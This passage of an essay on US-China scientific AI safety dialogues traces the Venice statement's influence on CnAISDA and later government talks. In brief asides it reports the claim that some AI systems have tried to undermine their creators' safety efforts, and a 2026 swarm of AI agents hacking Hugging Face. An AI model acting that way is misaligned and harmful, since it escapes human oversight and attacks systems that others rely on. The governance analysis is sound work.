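- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both think tanks linked to the industry ministry

All but the last two had someone on the list of Venice signatories.

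Zeng's role is the least clear. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the UN about a research network whose name nearly matched CnAISDA's Chinese name. Singer and colleagues count him among the people who built the association. His Institute of Automation is a member, but his new Beijing institute is not, which suggests he got only part of what he had hoped for.

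Nobody outside CnAISDA seems sure how it relates to the government. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible and think the support may have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. DigiChina saw no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office. According to Concordia AI, state media covered the launch extensively, but no government representative had publicly endorsed CnAISDA by the end of March 2025.

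Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not itself test AI models. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Three of CnAISDA's members (CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory) do test models, though outsiders cannot always judge the quality of their tests.

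The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is better evidence of the Venice dialogue's influence than the phrase "global public good", because some of its wording is almost the same as the Venice statement's.

| Subject | Venice statement | CnAISDA document |
|---|---|---|
| What safety institutes are for | "to advance testing, research and standards-setting" | "to accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
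| Agreement among scientists | "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| Warnings | "set early-warning thresholds" | "set early warning thresholds" |

The first two pairs are even closer in Chinese. The official Chinese translation of the Venice statement, published by Tsinghua AIR, and the Chinese version of the Paris document use the same string of thirteen characters to describe the work of the safety institutes. Both texts also cite international steps that show cooperation is possible despite geopolitical tensions. Whoever drafted the Paris document almost certainly had the Venice statement to hand, which would not be surprising, since signatories ran both institutes that hosted the launch.

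The Chinese institution took up only part of the Venice text. The drafters kept the early warnings and red lines, and they wanted the international community to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. Their six proposals leave out safety cases, compulsory registration of models, independent audits and penalties, which would have put the most direct obligations on Chinese developers. The drafters added the UN as the central platform and help for developing countries, both standard themes of Chinese diplomacy.

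It is harder to say whether it went any further. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. That is possible, but the party had already set its goal of a supervision system before the Venice meeting.

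Singer and colleagues wrote four months after CnAISDA's launch, and the Chinese leadership has since taken a more prominent role. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference, around the time China established the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Specialists discussed both events in DigiChina's *Forum*. Beijing now has a second international body for AI, with much more visible political support than CnAISDA had at its launch. American institutions also face a legal complication in dealing with CnAISDA, because BAAI is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

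### Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager

The five Western governance experts in Venice could take the proposals back to the institutions where they worked or had influence, but none had a mandate to commit a government to anything.

Hadfield, a legal scholar then moving to Johns Hopkins, argued for the statement's emergency agreements by asking in The New York Times whom you would call if there were an AI catastrophe six months from now. Under the statement's proposal, each country would first make some authority responsible for detecting and responding to AI incidents at home, and those authorities would then write a joint contingency plan. The domestic authorities need to come first because a joint plan is of little use until someone in each country is responsible for answering the call.

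CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a contact point at Tsinghua, but it has no staff of its own and could do little in an emergency except pass on messages. China's revised national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, is closer to what Hadfield had in mind. Concordia AI reported that the plan lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. However, the plan is a domestic measure and does not name a contact for foreign governments.

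Trager, a political scientist, co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. At Concordia AI's forum, he said that some parts of AI governance do not need international agreement. For the rest, he proposed common safety standards, an international reporting system that gives countries a reason to adopt them, and several institutions with different jobs. The Venice statement also uses incentives to get countries to comply, but it relies more on a single coordinating body.

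He also co-authored a paper that complicates the Venice statement's attempt to separate safety from competition over capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI more capable, and that some safety measures need advanced AI to work at all, so a government that shares such research may be helping a rival. This is a serious difficulty, and the Venice statement does not address it. They suggest identifying the kinds of safety work that can credibly be kept separate, perhaps including tools for interpreting models or testing their robustness, and passing sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries. The paper has 16 authors and cautions that they do not necessarily all agree with every point.

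### Mary Robinson, Tino Cuéllar and Sebastian Hallensleben

All three came on the second day, when the statement was already largely written. Robinson, a former president of Ireland, belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. As a former president, she could only make recommendations, but she could get the statement in front of presidents and prime ministers. She had an opportunity to do so later that month, when The Elders hosted an event around the UN's Summit of the Future.

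At Concordia AI's forum, Cuéllar, the Carnegie Endowment's president, said that international cooperation on AI should not involve only states, and that China and the United States had a common interest in sharing good practice on safety and evaluation. He also spoke there with Xue, who would sign the same statement as him two months later. Both acknowledged that their governments may have expected different things from the official talks on AI, and both saw value in meetings of experts outside government channels.

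Cuéllar's signature also affects how far to trust the evidence in this section, because he leads the institution that published the fullest study of CnAISDA, by Singer and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) takes no institutional positions on public policy, and nothing suggests that he influenced the study. A more direct tie is Oliver Guest, one of the study's three authors, who had written the 2023 handbook on AI safety dialogues with Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. People close to the dialogues have some reason to see CnAISDA as a success, and Singer and colleagues do call it "a significant victory" for the Chinese experts behind it. Their findings about what the association lacked deserve more confidence, because those findings are less convenient for them and because DigiChina and Concordia AI also found the government's role unclear.

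Hallensleben was the least famous of the three but probably had the most direct way to influence law. His committee, JTC 21, drafts standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the standards the EU adopts can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements, so a definition or test in a standard can affect products across Europe. The Venice signatories wanted countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks, and people who write standards know how to do that. In China, the cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended. The framework mentions the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable, and the committee's draft plan of January 2025 included future standards on loss of control. Hallensleben could not write the Venice proposals into European standards by himself, because national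 standards bodies, which had not been in Venice, vote on his committee's drafts.

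## What their participation showed about scientific contact

None of the Venice signatories could bind a government or a company, so the case for the meeting was largely that the contact itself was valuable. In September 2024, participants said the dialogue mattered because exchange between scientists was shrinking. They and their hosts compared it to the talks that helped control nuclear weapons, and one convener said governments were already using the results. Some of these claims can now be checked against later events.

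### Shrinking exchange

The scientists told Tobin that competition between the United States and China was reducing scientific exchange. Tobin's article has no figures for the decline, so the claim rests on the participants' own experience, which is some evidence of a decline but doesn't show its size.

Organised talks about AI, at least, have become more common. A dozen track 2 dialogues between China and the West existed by 2026, and a track 1.5 series that began in 2023 had AI on its agenda when it met in Beijing that August, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). This doesn't contradict the scientists, because more dialogues may be a sign that ordinary contact has become harder. Guest and colleagues recommended dialogues between these two countries partly because their strained relations made it unlikely that people would share safety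 information without help.

Some Venice signatories went on working together. In July 2025, Concordia AI co-hosted a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The other hosts included Cuéllar's Carnegie Endowment, Trager's initiative at Oxford, and the Tsinghua centres that Fu Ying and Xue Lan lead. The subject was close to the emergency preparedness agreements that all four had endorsed in Venice. Several of them had worked with each other's institutions before Venice, though, so the dialogue there can't be the only reason they cooperated.

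### The comparison with Pugwash

Bengio told Tobin that talks between American and Soviet scientists at the height of the Cold War had helped bring about the coordination that averted nuclear catastrophe. The Beijing statement had made the same comparison six months earlier. Gardels, writing in the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, cited the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. These conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and were first held in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels credits them with influencing the conventions against chemical and biological weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the partial ban on nuclear tests.

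The comparison with Pugwash holds in some ways. Both series brought together people from rival powers, without a mandate, to discuss a dangerous technology. Guest and colleagues point out that Soviet participants in Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. A similar imbalance between Chinese and Western participants therefore needn't make a dialogue useless. Guest and colleagues also draw on historians' work to show that the Pugwash scientists claimed to put national loyalties aside but never managed to. Still, believing they could seems to have helped them stay on good terms when their governments were not.

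Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics thought biased towards communism, and the Johnson administration avoided it for fear of political attack. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from AI companies, which protects it from the suspicion that they influence it, but critics could still accuse it of being soft on China.

The comparison is much weaker on who controls the technology. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so scientists could influence the owners by persuading governments. Private companies build most advanced AI, and most of the large ones had nobody in Venice. Verification is also harder. The test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Nobody can yet check from a distance whether a developer has trained a dangerous model,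 so the Venice signatories asked for a lot of research on verification.

China also had little involvement in Pugwash, so the precedent mostly concerns the Soviet Union. But Guest and colleagues suggest that the Cold War Soviet Union may be a better guide to present-day China than Cold War China is.

The lack of a treaty so far is poor evidence that IDAIS has failed. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fifteen years after it, whereas IDAIS was only three years old in October 2026.

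### Zhang's claim about governments

Zhang Ya-Qin made the boldest claim, saying in the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations.

He named no document, and no public document from Beijing or any other government seems to cite an IDAIS statement. The best evidence of borrowing is the wording of CnAISDA's Paris document, but an association of research institutions published it, five months after he spoke. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, has proposals for safety testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats. These resemble parts of the Venice statement, but they are common ideas in AI policy,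 and Concordia AI notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government.

Zhang may still be right, but nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it. Guest and colleagues expected participants to have most of their influence in private, through the organisations they belonged to, and officials often read things they never cite. According to IDAIS, Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing in March 2024 "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. That is the organisers' own description, and officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without going on to regulate.

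### Suspicion between the two countries

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who did not take part, told Tobin that each country fears the other will "zoom ahead" if its own developers slow down for safety. He expected that suspicion to last. If he is right, scientists can agree on every technical point without changing what either government does, and this is the main reason to doubt how much their contact can achieve.

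Guest and colleagues had a partial answer to this problem. A government may hold back from safety measures because it assumes the other side won't do the same. A joint statement makes it public knowledge that experts in both countries are worried. This weakens the assumption only a little, because a Chinese company or ministry may not act on the worries of scientists in Beijing.

Events in 2026 mostly support Sheehan's account. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. China called the accusation groundless. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite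 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. His was one of the most prominent American calls to slow down, and it included the fear that Sheehan had described.

### How freely the Chinese participants could speak

The Venice statement is a poor test of Guest and colleagues' fear that government ties might limit what Chinese participants can say. Two months before the meeting, the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety, so a Chinese scientist could sign a warning about AI without contradicting the leadership. A better test would be a subject on which the scientists and the leadership disagreed.

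The statement from the London dialogue in April 2026 comes closest to open dissent. The signatories, who included Yao and Zhang, wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put this into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delays especially important for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall those after release. Yao and Zhang were backing a rule that could hurt China's many developers of open models. Even this wasn't open dissent, since China's action plan of July 2025 had already proposed safety guidelines for open-source developers.

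Chinese participants can evidently say alarming things about AI and support rules stricter than China's. It is unclear whether they could publicly oppose a decision Beijing had already made, since the dialogues include no example of anyone trying.

Western participants run a different risk. Guest and colleagues warned that critics might accuse these participants of improper dealings with an adversary, or that officials might think they were conducting foreign policy without permission. They also worried that talk of very powerful AI could make people keener to build it, and that researchers might pass on technical insights. They thought this last risk was small, because anyone who wants to share a result can publish it, but still suggested that organisers consider leaving out researchers who work directly on the most capable systems. The Venice organisers invited very few people from companies,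 which reduced this risk but left out most of the people who would have to carry out the proposals.

### Whether the signatories could speak for a field

By a count of the lists IDAIS has published, 58 people signed at least one of the first four statements, 25 of them from Chinese institutions. Seven of those 25 worked at Tsinghua. Seven of the 58 signed all four: the four conveners, Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave.

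These are small numbers for a field with many thousands of researchers, and the organisers did not choose people at random. Guest and colleagues, including Heide, advised inviting people keen to collaborate on AI safety. That is sensible if the aim is a productive meeting, but it makes agreement likely from the start. The Venice consensus therefore shows that some eminent Chinese scientists shared the concerns of some eminent Western ones, but not how common those concerns were among scientists in China or the West.

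But the organisers don't need a representative sample. The same handbook recommends participants who are well connected to the groups a dialogue is meant to influence, and IDAIS has many such participants on the Chinese side.

### Shanghai and London

The series has at least continued. The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. Of its 32 signatories, 19 were among the 33 on the longer Venice list. Six of the 12 Venice signatories from Chinese institutions signed again, as did 13 of the other 21.

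| Venice signatories | Signed again in Shanghai | Did not sign in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institutions | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao | Zeng Yi, Tang Jie, Yang Yaodong, Yang Chao, Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Other institutions, or no post listed | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Sam Bowman, Benjamin Prud'homme, Dan Baer, Chen Xin, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan | Mary Robinson, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Sebastian Hallensleben, Lam Kwok-Yan, Ong Chen Hui, Dawn Nakagawa, Conor McGurk, Dawn Song (whose Venice signature is uncertain) |

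None of the three guests who came on the second day in Venice signed, and neither did the two Singaporeans. Nobody from BAAI signed either, though there is no evidence that its place on the US Entity List was the reason. Those who did not sign had not necessarily lost interest. Tang Jie signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and Zeng Yi spoke to an American audience in 2026.

Nine of the 13 people who signed in Shanghai but not in Venice came from Chinese institutions. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the government-linked think tank CAICT, and another, Zhu Yibo, had co-founded the AI developer StepFun. The share of signatories from Chinese institutions seems to depend a good deal on location. They made up 13 of 24 signatories in Beijing and 15 of 32 in Shanghai, but only 4 of 19 at Ditchley Park and 12 of 33 in Venice, where three of the 12 joined remotely.

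The Shanghai signatories repeated much of what earlier signatories had asked for, including safety assurance from developers and red lines that others can verify. Their main new claim was that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Earlier statements had mostly treated the loss of control as a future danger.

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Trager's Oxford initiative co-hosted it. All four conveners have now signed all five statements.

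The subject had changed again, and the London signatories wrote mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. They predicted that within a year such people would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate a response, and asked leading countries to share information about threats. The two governments may find this an easier subject than the race between them, because neither gains if a criminal group attacks a hospital.

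### Access to officials and politicians

In Shanghai, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as they had presented the red lines in Beijing. This appears to have been Hinton's first visit to China. Concordia AI reports that he, Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie also met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official summaries don't specify which risks came up, but a Politburo member is a very senior official for a visiting scientist to meet.

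At the conference that followed the dialogue, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support. No official had publicly confirmed this before, and the statement somewhat clarifies the links between the government and the Venice signatories who helped build the association.

The best-documented contact in the other direction took place on 30 April 2026, when Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. According to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four thought it plausible that people could lose control of advanced AI, and called its governance a global public good.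 Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks jointly. He also spoke favourably of China's way of regulating AI, in which government and industry cooperate.

Two Venice signatories were able to make this case at the US Congress at a time of such rivalry, which is a point in favour of scientific contact. But Sanders was one senator, outside the governing party, and had no power to open the safe zones that Xue wanted.

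### Official talks

Scientists kept meeting during a long gap in the official talks. The United States had sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting of May 2024, while China had sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China also saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

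The governments don't seem to have held another round of talks devoted to AI for more than two years. Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. Anthropic's Mythos model had come out the month before, and its ability to carry out cyberattacks had raised concern in both capitals, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat whom Chow quotes, gave a less idealistic reason for talking than any of the scientists had. She said dialogue lets Washington see where China is going with AI and what its weaknesses are.

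The new talks involved different people. Fudan University's analysts noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues because they already met often. The analysts expected subjects such as export controls to get more attention. The first round took place within trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said afterwards that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

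Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange in November, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen later that month, would advance the dialogue.

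### The incident channel and the Venice proposal

In 2024, Hadfield asked whom you would call in an AI catastrophe. The two governments have now begun to answer that question, but their answer differs from the one the Venice signatories proposed.

| | Venice proposal | Channel agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | AI safety authorities of many countries, through an international body | The US and Chinese governments |
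| What counts as an incident | Reporting alongside agreed red lines and warning thresholds | No public definition |
| What happens next | Contingency plans written in advance | No public plan |
| How countries ensure compliance | Verification, and possibly limits on market access | No public arrangement |

Specialists complain about the gaps in the right-hand column. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), argued that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned in July that leaders' support alone "produces a channel rather than a process", because agencies still have to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The Venice signatories had wanted national safety authorities to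 do much of that work.

Bessent presented the alert channel as an American proposal, and nothing published seems to connect it with IDAIS, so it shouldn't be credited to the Venice dialogue. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and the American and Chinese governments had more recent reasons to want one. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

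The channel qualifies Sheehan's doubt. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. But it also doesn't require either country to slow down, so it sidesteps the problem Sheehan described. The other side might not answer, either. When American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.
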